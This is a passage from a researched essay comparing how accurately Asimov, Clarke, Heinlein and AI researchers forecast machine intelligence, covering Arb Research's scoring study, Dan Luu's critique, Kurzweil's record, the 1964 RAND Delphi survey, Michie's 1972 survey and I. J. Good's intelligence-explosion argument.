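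Minsky told *Discover* that he advised on what HAL should look like. The designers had built a fancy computer covered in coloured labels, but he told Kubrick that a real one would just be a lot of little black boxes, and Kubrick scrapped the set. Minsky said he had nothing to do with the plot and that Kubrick wouldn't tell him what HAL would do. In another part of the 2011 interview, *I created part of "2001"* (Minsky, 2011), he said that Kubrick told him some of what happened in the film, and that he sketched the mechanical hands of the ship's pod on the back of an envelope. The accounts are just about compatible if Kubrick described some scenes but didn't say what HAL would do.

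Minsky's memory of what he forecast is more doubtful. Kubrick asked him whether computers would be able to speak coherently by 2001. Minsky recalled answering that their voices would be very good, but that they probably wouldn't understand very well what they were saying. He said this had turned out to be true. He was right about understanding, but Stork, writing in 2001, listed speech among the things that had fallen far short of HAL.

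Minsky's caution is also hard to reconcile with his public statements. In 1967 he predicted that artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation, yet he recalled expecting, a year or two earlier, that the computers of 2001 would not understand their own words. He may have been more careful in private than in print, or at 83 he may have remembered giving the answer that events had since proved right. Either way, the conversation can't explain Clarke's optimism. If Minsky did give that answer, Clarke and Kubrick ignored it when they created HAL.

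Records made at the time are more reliable, though they can be wrong too. By Christmas 1964 Clarke had a rough draft of the first two-thirds of the novel, but his log gave the impression that he had essentially finished it, and he later admitted that he had believed this himself. In a letter of March 1984, Asimov wrote that he had been using his word processor for nearly four years, when he had owned it for less than three. His letter implies that he had the machine in 1980, around the time he was telling a correspondent that he was afraid to get one.

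## Studies that scored the writers' predictions

In 2022 the firm Arb Research collected more than 450 long-range predictions from the non-fiction of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein and judged whether each had come true. It then calculated each writer's hit rate, the share of correct predictions among those judged correct or incorrect. Most of the predictions are not about thinking machines, so the study is only indirect evidence of how well the writers forecast machine intelligence.

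### How Arb built its list

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity. A common reply was that nobody can say anything useful about the distant future. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* describes how he tested that claim. The economist Tyler Cowen had already asked how good past thinkers were at predicting the future, and had warned against looking only at people famous for getting something big right. Karnofsky wanted people who had predicted things somewhat like advances in AI and had probably thought about them with some care, but who had not become famous by being right.

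He vaguely remembered that science fiction had a "Big Three", searched for the phrase, and took the names that came up. He looked briefly at their predictions to check that they were relevant, but says he did not try another group and discard it. A good record would have helped his argument about AI, so it matters that he chose the writers before anyone had scored their predictions.

Arb's Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin gathered digital copies of as much of the writers' non-fiction as they could find. They collected 475 files of books, essays and interviews, about a third of the writers' non-fiction. They excluded fiction, so fictional machines such as Robbie the nursemaid and HAL did not count as predictions. They found predictions partly by searching automatically for typical wording and partly by reading.

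Contractors helped to score each prediction as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, a label that also covered near misses. The scorers noted whether it concerned what a technology could do, technology and the economy, or technology and culture, and dropped anything with no bearing on technology. They also gave it a difficulty score:

- 1: already generally known
- 2: the consensus among experts
- 3: speculative, but in line with a trend
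- 4: beyond the trend, or oddly detailed
- 5: prescient, with no trend to go on

Most of the predictions had no clear date. Arb generally assumed that these looked as far ahead as the same writer's dated predictions did on average. Suppose a writer's dated predictions look forty years ahead on average, and in 1970 he also wrote that robots would one day clean houses. Arb would treat this as a forecast for 2010. If the robots arrived in 2015, his prediction would be marked wrong because of the dates he gave for other things.

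Karnofsky did not ask Arb to record how confident the writers were. He cared more about whether they could make predictions that were not obvious and sometimes came true.

### The results

Karnofsky kept only the predictions with horizons of at least thirty years, which were nearly all of them. The last column below shows the results if ambiguous predictions count as misses.

| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Hit rate | Ambiguous as misses |
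|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Asimov's hit rate comes from only 52 predictions, so luck could have moved it a good deal. A 95 per cent confidence interval gives a rough range for the underlying success rate:

0.44 ± 1.96 × √(0.44 × 0.56 ÷ 52) = 0.44 ± 0.13

The formula gives a range of about 31 to 58 per cent for Asimov, 41 to 52 per cent for Clarke and 20 to 43 per cent for Heinlein. On these totals alone, Asimov's lead over Heinlein could easily be luck. The real uncertainty is wider than these ranges because the formula assumes that predictions succeed or fail independently, which they don't. Asimov's forecasts of automated work and widespread boredom by 2014, for example, failed together.

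Karnofsky also published counts for narrower groups of predictions. Subtracting his counts for technology predictions from the totals gives the second row below, which covers predictions about technology's effects on the economy and culture. The table leaves out ambiguous predictions.

| Group | Asimov | Clarke | Heinlein |
|---|---|---|---|
| What technology could do | 11 of 15 (73%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 14 of 34 (41%) |
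| Its effects on the economy and culture | 12 of 37 (32%) | 44 of 110 (40%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |
| Difficulty 4 or 5 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 14 of 24 (58%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |
| Difficult, about technology, and clearly dated | 5 of 6 (83%) | 6 of 11 (55%) | 0 of 1 |

All three writers predicted what technology could do more accurately than what it would do to people, even if ambiguous predictions count as misses. Scientific American's *Asimov’s Predictions from 1964*, an informal report card on his World's Fair article, likewise concluded that technology had been fairly easy to foresee and human nature had not. Asimov believed that the effects of an invention are the part most worth predicting, which may well be true, but he was much worse at predicting them than at predicting the technology itself.

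Asimov's 73 per cent for technology, the most flattering of the study's high scores, depends on leaving out ambiguous predictions. He had eleven correct predictions, four incorrect and eight ambiguous, so the score is 11 ÷ 15. Counting the ambiguous ones as misses lowers it to 11 ÷ 23, or 48 per cent. More than a third of his technology predictions were ambiguous, so how they are counted affects his score more than the other writers' scores.

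Arb's own summary figures, which it called "strict tech accuracy", are lower than Karnofsky's: 57 per cent for Asimov, 48 for Clarke and 36 for Heinlein. The treatment of ambiguous predictions cannot fully explain the difference. Counting them all as misses would lower Karnofsky's figures to 48, 43 and 35 per cent, below Arb's, and giving each one the same partial credit doesn't reproduce Arb's figures for all three writers either. The two must therefore have used somewhat different lists. Karnofsky left out predictions with short horizons, and Arb kept correcting its files as readers found mistakes. There are so few predictions that small changes to the lists are enough to produce the difference. For example, adding one hit and five misses to Asimov's fifteen would bring him down to 12 out of 21, or 57 per cent.

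Predictions scored as difficult should fail more often than easy ones, but Asimov's and Clarke's difficult predictions came true slightly more often than their others. The most likely reason is hindsight. In 2022, the scorers had to guess how surprising an idea had been decades earlier, and they already knew which ideas had worked. Asimov's prediction that people would read books on a telephone screen is easy to admire now that doing so is common. A scorer may be less impressed by an equally original idea that did not come true.

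Heinlein is the exception, with one success in seventeen difficult predictions. If he and Asimov had been equally good at these, a gap this large in Asimov's favour would occur by chance only about once in 200 tries. Heinlein's low score is due in large part to what he chose to predict. Karnofsky found that he predicted outlandish things about space travel and ruled out things that are probably impossible, such as time travel. Heinlein also said in one place that people would probably still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that the cold would be conquered, which guaranteed him one hit and one miss.

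### What a guess would have scored

Nobody knows what share of predictions an ordinary person of the time would have got right. Karnofsky concedes that there is no clear benchmark, and asks whether getting half right is any better than listing things that might happen and tossing a coin for each. He says readers should look at the predictions and judge how hard they were. On that basis, he found Asimov impressive, Clarke fairly solid and Heinlein poor, and called the three together "mediocre" but not hopeless.

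Asimov was wrong in 56 per cent of his resolved predictions, Clarke in 53 per cent and Heinlein in 68 per cent. By that measure, all three did worse than someone who had predicted that none of their forecasts would come true.

But even odds would have been unreasonable for many of these predictions. Ten of Asimov's 21 difficult predictions came true. That is a remarkable result if well-informed readers of the day would have given each a 20 per cent chance, since only about four should then have succeeded, but it is the expected result if they would have given each a 50 per cent chance. No one recorded those odds. Searching old magazines for what sceptics said about the same ideas would be slow, but it would provide a better baseline than a modern scorer's impression.

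Some of Asimov's correct predictions look hard to get by guessing. He wrote in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though people would be planning a crewed expedition. Both parts were correct, and the prediction was restrained for the middle of the race to the Moon. In the same article he wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke's correct predictions were often cautious. In 1950, for example, he said that the first spacecraft to survey the planets would probably orbit them without landing. He was bolder in some predictions that failed, such as fusion-powered factories that would extract copper and magnesium from the sea, perhaps before the end of the century.

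### Whether fame helped to pick the winners

Karnofsky thought he had avoided choosing people for their accuracy, because the Big Three became famous for writing entertaining fiction. One reader of his article objected that science-fiction writers take several decades to become classics. If events in that time make a writer's books look ridiculous, people may stop reading them, so the writers who are still read may be better forecasters than average.

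This could be true, but the effect is probably small. All three men were famous long before 2000, when most of their long-range predictions could not yet be checked. Arb also scored essays that most of the writers' readers never saw. Heinlein remained one of the Big Three despite a prediction record that Karnofsky called bad.

A better objection is that Asimov's score is a poor guide to how any thoughtful person would do, because he wrote popular science for decades and editors and broadcasters paid him to talk about the future. The choice of texts may also have raised his score. Arb used what it could find in digital form, and an old article is more likely to be online if people have shared it for looking prophetic. The World's Fair article was widely shared for that reason in 2014.

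### One sentence, three verdicts

Arb offered readers money for each mistake they found, and the corrections show how much the scoring depends on interpretation. Heinlein had predicted a continent-wide electronic "brain" for air traffic, which the scorers first marked correct, apparently because aircraft have autopilots and the US Air Force had an airborne command post. A reader pointed out that Heinlein meant a computer that flew the aircraft. One of Arb's data collectors agreed, explained that the team had already caught the error but fixed it in the wrong copy of the data, and changed the verdict to ambiguous. The reader thought it should be a complete miss.

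The reader was right about Heinlein's prediction. In 1980 Heinlein wrote that a totally automated system ought to be built, and that computers should make all routine take-offs and landings, more than 99.9 per cent of the total. In 2026 human controllers still direct air traffic, with a great deal of help from computers. Wright also took the prediction to mean central control, in a column on Heinlein's list that he wrote to answer a critic, Justin Rye.

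A single change of this kind matters for a writer with few successes. If 14 of Heinlein's 34 technology predictions are correct, rescoring one of the 14 as ambiguous lowers his hit rate from 41 to 39 per cent, and rescoring it as incorrect lowers the rate to 38 per cent.

Context can also justify a verdict that looks unfair. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel was much less than fifty years away. Arb marked him wrong, although people were in orbit by 1961, and the same reader protested. The data collector replied that the surrounding passage describes a couple whose frail Aunt Jane has retired to the Moon, so Heinlein meant travel for ordinary people. That seems the better reading, but someone who saw only the sentence about space travel would have marked the prediction correct.

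A scorer can also get the date wrong. Arb recorded Asimov as predicting in 1990 that people would build permanent cities in space within ten years. When a reader asked why Asimov had suddenly become so reckless, Arb rechecked the passage and found no date more precise than the year 3000, so it moved the prediction to the list of those that nobody can check yet.

### Luu's stricter standard

The programmer Dan Luu scored a different group, the people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, and reached a much harsher conclusion. He gave Ray Kurzweil 7 per cent, the physicist Michio Kaku 3 per cent and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10 per cent, the highest score on the list. He blamed their failures on a shallow grasp of the subjects they discussed, too much faith in exponential growth, and a habit of never examining past mistakes.

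Luu then criticised how Karnofsky had used Arb's results. Karnofsky's hit rates exclude both near misses and ambiguous predictions, but Luu argued that near misses should count as misses. Karnofsky's tables don't separate the two groups, so the exact effect of this change can't be calculated. Counting both groups as failures lowers the writers' hit rates to 35, 40 and 28 per cent, and counting only the near misses could not lower them further.

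He also found entries marked correct that he did not consider predictions. In one, the writer asks whether the public would lose interest in professional sport if computers made the results more predictable, or whether enough uncertainty would remain. In another, the computer's power to foster human creativity "may well be utilized to its fullest". When Asimov stated that pollution would become more apparent, he was only saying that an existing trend would continue.

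This is Luu's strongest point, because vague predictions inflate the hit rate. They rarely turn out false, so nearly all of them count as hits. If five of Asimov's 23 correct predictions were this vague, removing them would lower his hit rate from 44 to 38 per cent.

Luu's last objection is that a hit rate on loose predictions can't support confidence in precise forecasts about AI. Arb itself noted that almost none of the predictions were that a particular technology would pass a particular mark by a particular year. The predicted changes also differ in size, and getting the telephone screen right is weak evidence that anyone can foresee machines taking over scientific research.

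Karnofsky argued that forecasts of transformative AI would deserve attention even if they were no better than the Big Three's, because a substantial chance of something so important is worth taking seriously. This argument allows for the writers being unreliable, so it is more modest than some of this criticism suggests. But it does depend on their hits being real forecasts, and Luu showed that some were not. Luu also granted that the three writers would do considerably better than the futurists he assessed, even under stricter scoring.

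Luu's requirement that every part of a prediction be true also has a drawback. Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that massively parallel neural networks and genetic algorithms would be in wide use by 2019. By then neural networks were running on phones and in data centres all over the world. Luu marked the prediction wrong, pointing to the word "and", because genetic algorithms had remained a minor technique. His reading is defensible, but the mark would mislead a reader who wanted to know whether Kurzweil had foreseen the rise of neural networks.

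### A language model as the judge

Arb's project took about eight person-weeks, five of them spent collecting texts, so few people will repeat it by hand for other writers. Spicer, who works at Sage, an organisation that builds forecasting tools, tried to reduce the work of extracting and scoring predictions. *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* describes his test of whether language models could do both for a single article.

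He started with OpenAI's GPT-4o and Asimov's *New York Times* article, but the company's content filter kept blocking his requests. Removing the references to thermonuclear war did not help, and he began to suspect that the filter was blocking them because of the newspaper's lawsuit against OpenAI. He switched to the *Toronto Star* article about 2019. GPT-4o then found between 6 and 17 predictions in the same text, even with settings meant to make its output repeatable. A newer model, o1, found between 12 and 17.

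In the run that Spicer considered representative, the model found 15 predictions and Arb had 14. In a separate request, a language model matched the two lists. Every prediction the model found matched an entry on Arb's list, sometimes with two or more matching the same entry, and together they covered ten of Arb's 14. The model missed two predictions about birth rates, one about a space station and one about returning to the Moon in force. Spicer thinks that it left out the birth rates because he had asked only for predictions related to technology, and that it merged the other two with similar predictions about space.

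The model and Arb gave the same score to seven of the ten predictions that matched. With so few predictions, this result is compatible with an underlying rate of agreement anywhere from 40 to 89 per cent. Spicer had also adjusted his instructions several times to bring the model's scores closer to Arb's, because the model was generally harsher. The agreement therefore shows that a model can be instructed to score roughly as Arb did, but it is not independent evidence that Arb scored correctly.

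Luu thought Arb too generous, and the model also leaned toward harsher scoring before Spicer corrected it. Spicer did not ask it to rate difficulty, which he expected to be harder to automate than sorting predictions by type. A model trained only on text from before a forecast might have an advantage in rating difficulty, because later events could not influence its estimate of how likely the idea had looked.

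### Kurzweil, Kahn and Wiener

Ray Kurzweil is a useful comparison because he attached dates to many predictions about computers, and several people have scored them. Their results differ greatly.

| Judge | Predictions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147, made since the 1990s | 86% correct or nearly so |
| Volunteers, 2013 | 172 made in 1999 about 2009 | About as many true as false |
| Volunteers, 2020 | 105 made in 1999 about 2019 | False outnumber true by almost three to one |
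| Luu | 59 from a list on Wikipedia | 7% correct |

Kurzweil and Luu scored different lists of predictions, which explains some of the gap between 86 and 7 per cent. The list Luu used omits Kurzweil's 1990 prediction that a computer would beat the best human chess player by 2000, which came true in 1997. But the difference in lists is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Kurzweil was also marking his own work, while Luu read every sentence as literally as he could.

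The volunteers' results are a less fair compromise than they look, because of how the ratings were collected and counted. Stuart Armstrong organised both projects and let people skip predictions. In the first, eight people supplied 506 ratings, about three for each prediction, and only Armstrong rated every prediction. For the second, Karnofsky reports that 52 per cent of the predictions were plainly false. Luu pointed out that totals of this kind add together everyone's ratings, so a prediction with many raters counts more than one with few. When he instead averaged the ratings for each prediction, only 3 of the 105 were plainly true and 32 were plainly false. The other 70 fell in between.

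Kurzweil consistently did worse over twenty years than over ten in these results. Some of his failures were a matter of timing, and a hit rate counts a forecast that is four years early the same as one that never comes true. For 2019 he predicted computers that could make their own art and music in every field, and people who formed deep relationships with automated personalities and wanted rights for them. Both predictions were wrong in 2019, but within about five years programs were producing pictures and songs on request, and protests over GPT-4o had shown that people were attached to such personalities, though few demanded rights for them. Karnofsky describes Kurzweil as too aggressive overall, with some notable hits, which seems right for his predictions about machines.

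Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener were professional forecasters at the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation. Their book *The Year 2000* (1967) was one of the best-known works of forecasting. A 2002 paper judged about 45 per cent of the book's forecasts accurate, almost the same as Asimov's and Clarke's hit rates.

Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, who summarised the paper, took Kahn and Wiener to be claiming 90 to 95 per cent confidence, which would make them wildly overconfident. Karnofsky thought instead that people who make interesting predictions often get 40 to 50 per cent of them right, and look foolish mainly because they sound so certain. He is right to separate accuracy from confidence, but the evidence for his 40 to 50 per cent range is weaker than he suggests. Two other studies he mentions found accuracy of 76 and 37 per cent, and each figure depends on how adventurous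 the forecasters were. Arb's study does not show whether the science-fiction writers were overconfident, because they seldom gave odds and Arb did not try to estimate any.

### Computers and robots alone

Richard Albright's 2002 paper on Kahn and Wiener found that about 80 per cent of their forecasts on computers and communications had come true, far more than in any other field. Chips had been getting cheaper and faster at a steady rate, so people who extended the trend did well. But those forecasts were mostly about what people would do with better equipment, and the trend in equipment was no guide to when a machine would understand a conversation.

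The same difference matters for Arb's files, where machines are a minority interest. Many of Clarke's entries concern the details of rocketry, and space travel dominates Heinlein's. Five entries about computers or robots have come up in the published discussion of the study:

| Prediction | Arb's verdict | Strict verdict |
|---|---|---|
| People read documents and books on a telephone screen by 2014 (Asimov) | Correct | Correct |
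| Robot explorers all over Mars by 1983 (Clarke) | Incorrect | Incorrect; two landers had worked there |
| An electronic "brain" controls all aircraft (Heinlein) | Ambiguous, after correction | Incorrect |
| Computers might make sport too predictable | Correct | Not a forecast |
| Computers may well foster creativity to the full | Correct | Not a forecast |

Arb's verdicts give a hit rate of three out of four (75 per cent), and the strict verdicts give one out of three (33 per cent). Neither figure means much, because five entries are far too few and people quoted them to praise or complain about them.

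A slightly larger set of claims comes from Asimov's articles on 2014 and 2019, both of which Arb used. His claims about computers and robots in those articles had a hit rate of 64 per cent. Only eleven of them were resolved, so the confidence interval runs from about 35 to 85 per cent, which is too wide to show that Asimov predicted machines better than other subjects.

The engineer J. Storrs Hall scored predictions differently, by how much of each promised technology had arrived. A few years before ChatGPT, he put industrial robots at 100 per cent of what people had predicted for the present, home robots at 90 per cent and AI at 80 per cent. He gave Clarke's global library 150 per cent, since the internet does more than Clarke had promised. Partial credit suits inventions that arrive gradually, but it is hard to say what 80 per cent of artificial intelligence would be. The 90 per cent for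 home robots is also very generous if the prediction was a robot housemaid, since the actual product is a robot vacuum cleaner.

None of these scores covers when a machine would think as well as a person. Asimov never gave a year for that. Clarke's forecasts made in 1964, about 1970 and 2001 all failed, if "another generation" in the 1964 forecast means thirty years. The entry for "artificial intelligence" in his chart is too ambiguous to score. Heinlein was right to call manlike robots wildly unlikely by 2000. By Arb's formula, one forecast out of four was correct, and it predicted that something would not happen.

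## The writers compared with AI researchers and expert panels

In the 1960s, people building AI programs made some of the boldest forecasts, and several missed by more years than Clarke did. Their colleagues were more cautious in surveys. The writers and the experts also overlapped, since Asimov and Clarke both took part in the best-known expert survey of the period.

### Simon, Minsky and Moravec

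Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer who later won the Nobel prize in economics, wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The book collects earlier lectures and essays, and this claim dates from 1960, so the deadline was either 1980 or 1985. In 1985 no program could do a secretary's job. Companies were buying expert systems by then, but each applied hundreds or thousands of hand-written rules to one narrow job, such as choosing the parts for a customer's computer.

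Simon had seen real progress by 1956, when he and Allen Newell had a program, the Logic Theorist, that proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the foundations of mathematics. In 1958 they forecast that within ten years a computer would become chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of programs. A program settled the Robbins conjecture, an open question in algebra, in 1996, and Deep Blue won its chess match in 1997, both almost thirty years after the deadline.

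The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who attacked such forecasts at the time, liked his brother Stuart's comparison with a monkey that climbs a tree and claims to be making progress towards the Moon. Simon and Newell had no way of telling how far one success had brought them, though the comparison is a little unfair because computers did win the chess title.

In 1967, Marvin Minsky forecast that researchers would substantially solve artificial intelligence within a generation, a deadline that passed around 1997. In November 1970, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him in *Life* magazine as saying that in three to eight years a machine would have the general intelligence of an average human being and be able to read Shakespeare and grease a car. Minsky later said that Darrach had misquoted him, so the quotation is weak evidence of what he believed. Darrach also wrote that other researchers found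 the timetable optimistic and commonly estimated fifteen years instead.

Hans Moravec had argued since the mid-1970s that AI researchers were above all short of computing power, and he based his dates on how fast it was growing. He knew from his work on robot vision roughly how much computing it takes to detect edges and movement as the human retina does. In a paper of 1998 he put this at 1,000 million instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina's nerve tissue, so he scaled up:

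1,000 million × 100,000 = 100 trillion instructions a second

He expected cheap machines to reach this speed in the 2020s, and he was about right. A graphics card released in 2022 for about $1,600 can do about 80 trillion arithmetic operations a second.

Moravec's forecasts for robots have been less accurate. In *Mind Children* (1988), he expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years, or by 2038. In *Robot* (1999), he expected machines to be about as capable as a lizard by 2010, a mouse by 2020, a monkey by 2030 and a person by 2040. The 2040 forecast can't be judged yet, but no robot on sale in 2020 could learn a new task as a mouse can, although the computing power was affordable by then. Moravec's own paradox would lead one to expect robots to struggle with this. His date for human-level robots moved by only two years between the two books, whereas Clarke's moved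 by decades.

### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes, gave the argument that Clarke and Vinge both borrowed. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined such a machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. The rest follows in a few steps:

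1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine would therefore be better than people at designing machines.
3. People designed the first one, so it could design a better one than itself.
4. The better machine could do the same again, and so could each of its successors.

Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make. He added the condition, included in a passage on Bookmate, that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People often omit this condition. The version in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* ends just before it.

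The weak point is step 4. A machine may be able to improve its own design, but not by much. Suppose the first redesign adds 50 points on some scale of ability, and each later one adds half as much as the one before. The total gain is 50 + 25 + 12.5 + …, which never exceeds 100. If every redesign adds another 50 points, ability grows without limit, but an explosion also needs the redesigns to speed up. If the first takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of them will fit into two years, provided that nothing slower, such as building a chip factory, holds them up. Good's argument does not show which case is real. Ted Chiang's compiler, which gains nothing from a second pass, is an extreme example of diminishing gains.

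Boys Who Cried AI quotes Good's forecast of such a machine within the twentieth century. He probably made the forecast before the date on his paper. According to flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, the paper grew out of talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963, and he finished the first draft that April. He was therefore looking about 37 years ahead, close to how far Clarke looked for the "artificial intelligence" entry in his 1962 chart.

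Good's forecast failed, but "more probable than not" commits him to little more than even odds, so one failure is weak evidence of poor judgment. He also wrongly thought that designing the machine would require a better understanding of the brain, human thought, or both, and he spent much of the paper on a theory of how groups of brain cells might store meanings. Engineers have since built machines that can prove theorems without such a theory.

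I. J. Good's "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. James Barrat reports in *Our Final Invention* (2013) that by 1998 Good suspected the word "survival" should be "extinction". Good still expected someone to build the machine, but he no longer thought people should want it.

### The RAND survey of 1964

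The RAND Corporation, an American research institute that worked mainly for the air force, tried to replace individual guesses with a procedure. Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. The experts never meet and do not know who gave which answer. The method is meant to let them exchange arguments without being swayed by fame or eloquence, or being embarrassed to change their minds.

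Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people and got answers from 82, of whom 35 worked at RAND. They formed six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel answered four questionnaires about two months apart. The first asked for possible developments, and the later ones asked for dates. People with unusual answers had to give reasons, which the organisers then showed to everyone else.

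The 82 included five writers. The list of outsiders who allowed RAND to print their names includes Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, along with the mathematician Richard Hamming and the physicist Dennis Gabor. It does not show who sat on which panel, so we cannot know whether Asimov or Clarke answered the questions about thinking machines. The bibliography includes Clarke's *Profiles of the Future*. The scientists' median date for the breeding of intelligent apes or dolphins for low-grade labour was 2020. This was one of Clarke's favourite ideas, but the suggestions were anonymous and someone else may have sent it in.

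The most relevant question went to the automation panel, which had 10 to 19 respondents per round. Gordon and Helmer first asked when computers would become "the most significant intelligence on earth". Opinions were sharply divided, and at least a quarter of the answers were "never". Gordon and Helmer blamed the wording and asked instead when a machine would be able to understand standard IQ tests and score above 150. In the last round they added that "understand" meant only answering questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams.

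| Round | Median date | Middle half of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Third | 1995 | 1985 to 2025 |
| Fourth | 1990 | 1984 to 2000 |

The range shrank from forty years to sixteen, and all of it was wrong. In 1990 the best chess programs could sometimes beat a grandmaster, but no program could read an IQ test it had never seen. In 2023 the Finnish psychologist Eka Roivainen gave ChatGPT most of the verbal part of a standard adult IQ test and estimated its verbal IQ at 155. If that result counts, the median was 33 years too early. ChatGPT could not attempt the parts of the test that used pictures or blocks, and it may well have seen similar questions in training, so the date would be later by a stricter standard.

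Some panel members had argued for an earlier date because they expected researchers to solve the general problem of pattern recognition first. That problem remained unsolved until after 2012. Between the two rounds, the organisers passed this argument on to the others. In the second round, the median was five years earlier, and the forecasts were closer together but less accurate. The tighter wording may also have moved the date, since it made the task sound easier.

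Gordon and Helmer also worked out how uncertainty grew with distance. Across the panels, if half the respondents expected something within *x* years, the middle half of the answers typically ran from

two-thirds of *x* to five-thirds of *x*

For an event the panel expected in 2000, 36 years ahead, this gives a range of 24 to 60 years, or 1988 to 2024. The panel expected the IQ machine in 26 years, so a typical range would have been about 1981 to 2007. The panel's actual range was narrower, mostly because it ended earlier.

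They also asked people for the year by which they were 90 per cent sure an event would happen. That year was typically 1.8 times as far away as the year for even odds. For the IQ machine, this ratio gives about 47 years (26 × 1.8), or 2011, which would still have been about twelve years too early.

So far, the order the panel predicted has also been almost exactly backwards. The chart of results, arranged by median date, puts robots for refuse collection and household work just before the IQ machine, and automatic driving after it. Companies were selling rides in driverless taxis in Phoenix by 2020, the verbal IQ result followed in 2023, and household robots still fail at many simple jobs. Gordon and Helmer's written summary is less definite about housework, however, and mentions household robots by name only in its sketch of the world in 2100.

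The respondents made the same mistake about jobs as Asimov. They expected the automation of offices and services to displace a quarter of the workforce by the late 1970s, and a third of the panel foresaw social upheaval. They rated retraining and creating new kinds of work near the top of a list of ten possible remedies, and put a law to protect household and service jobs from automation last. That low rating was sensible, because household jobs have needed little protection.

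RAND's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020) concludes that many of the study's predictions came true, including those of artificial organs and oral contraceptives. Both already existed in some form in 1964. The method worked fairly well for things that laboratories had begun to produce, but poorly for machines that nobody knew how to build. Gordon and Helmer had warned that it could not predict unexpected breakthroughs and that the results should be treated with some reservation.

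### Michie's survey

Donald Michie, another wartime codebreaker, founded the AI group at the University of Edinburgh. In 1972 he asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI when a computer would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. They could choose 5, 10, 20 or 50 years, or more than 50. He reported in *Nature* the following year that most chose 50 or more.

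The respondents who chose 50 years were predicting 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. By this report's scoring definition, that was too early, and those who chose more than 50 years have been right so far. No other group of researchers from that period did as well. Two years earlier, Darrach had the impression that fifteen years was a common estimate in the same field.

One explanation is that the people whom journalists and publishers quote are bolder than their colleagues. Another is that researchers may have been gloomier by 1972, because machine translation had lost most of its American funding and programs of every kind were proving hard to extend beyond small examples. Both are probably true. The survey does show that Simon and Minsky did not speak for everyone in the field.

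### Writers and researchers side by side

The table puts the main dated forecasts together. "A generation" again counts as thirty years.

| Forecaster | Made in | Ability | Date given | State of the art at that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon | 1960, reprinted 1965 | Any work a man can do | 1980 or 1985 | Expert systems for single narrow jobs |
| Clarke | 1964 | Computers start to think | About 1994 | Strong chess programs; little understanding of language |
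| RAND panel | 1964 | IQ above 150 | 1990 | No program could read an unseen test |
| Good | 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine | By 2000 | Deep Blue; dictation software with frequent mistakes |
| Heinlein | 1965 | Manlike robots | Wildly unlikely by 2000 | Honda's Asimo could walk |
| Minsky | 1967 | AI substantially solved | About 1997 | As for Good |
| Clarke | About 1970 | Ultraintelligent machine | Probably by 2001 | As for Good |
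| Michie's respondents | 1972 | Adult human level | Mostly 2022 or later | ChatGPT |
| Asimov | 1977 | Machines equal, then surpass us | Hundreds of years, perhaps tens | Not due |
| Moravec | 1988 | Robots with human intelligence common | 2038 | Not due |
| Vinge | 1993 | Superhuman intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Still open |
| Clarke | 2001 | Human level | 2020 | GPT-3, which wrote fluently but often lost the thread |

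Every failed forecast in the table was too early, which is the only way a forecast can fail until human-level intelligence arrives. The failed forecasts still differ in how early they were. Simon's deadline passed at least 41 years ago, Minsky's about 29, Good's 26, and Clarke's two later deadlines 25 and 6. The famous researchers were therefore somewhat less accurate than the most optimistic of the writers. The two most cautious forecasts came from a writer, Heinlein, and from a survey of mostly less famous researchers.

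There are too few forecasts to prove that writers forecast better. Clarke had an advantage in his 2001 forecast because he could see forty years of other people's failed forecasts. He had taken his forecast of about 1970 largely from Good, so the two forecasts should hardly count as separate errors. Asimov avoided a miss by giving a range of centuries.

Forecasters can predict narrower abilities too late, and experts have recently made this mistake more often. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, specialists gave an AI system an 8.6 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on short-range questions, gave it 2.3 per cent. Two systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, several years earlier than the specialists had expected. Simon and Newell, by contrast, had predicted progress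 in mathematics nearly thirty years too early.

### Ninety-five predictions

A dozen hand-picked forecasts can't show whether experts in general do better than other people. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford, and Kaj Sotala published an analysis of a much larger collection assembled by the Singularity Institute, a research organisation in California. The collection held 257 predictions about AI, going back to Alan Turing in 1950, and 95 of them gave some kind of date for human-level AI.

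Armstrong and Sotala reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year, as close as possible to the speaker's middle estimate, and marked each speaker as an expert or a non-expert. More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years in the future, whether they were made in the 1960s or the 2000s. The experts' predictions were similar to the non-experts', and those that had already failed were similar to those whose dates had not yet passed.

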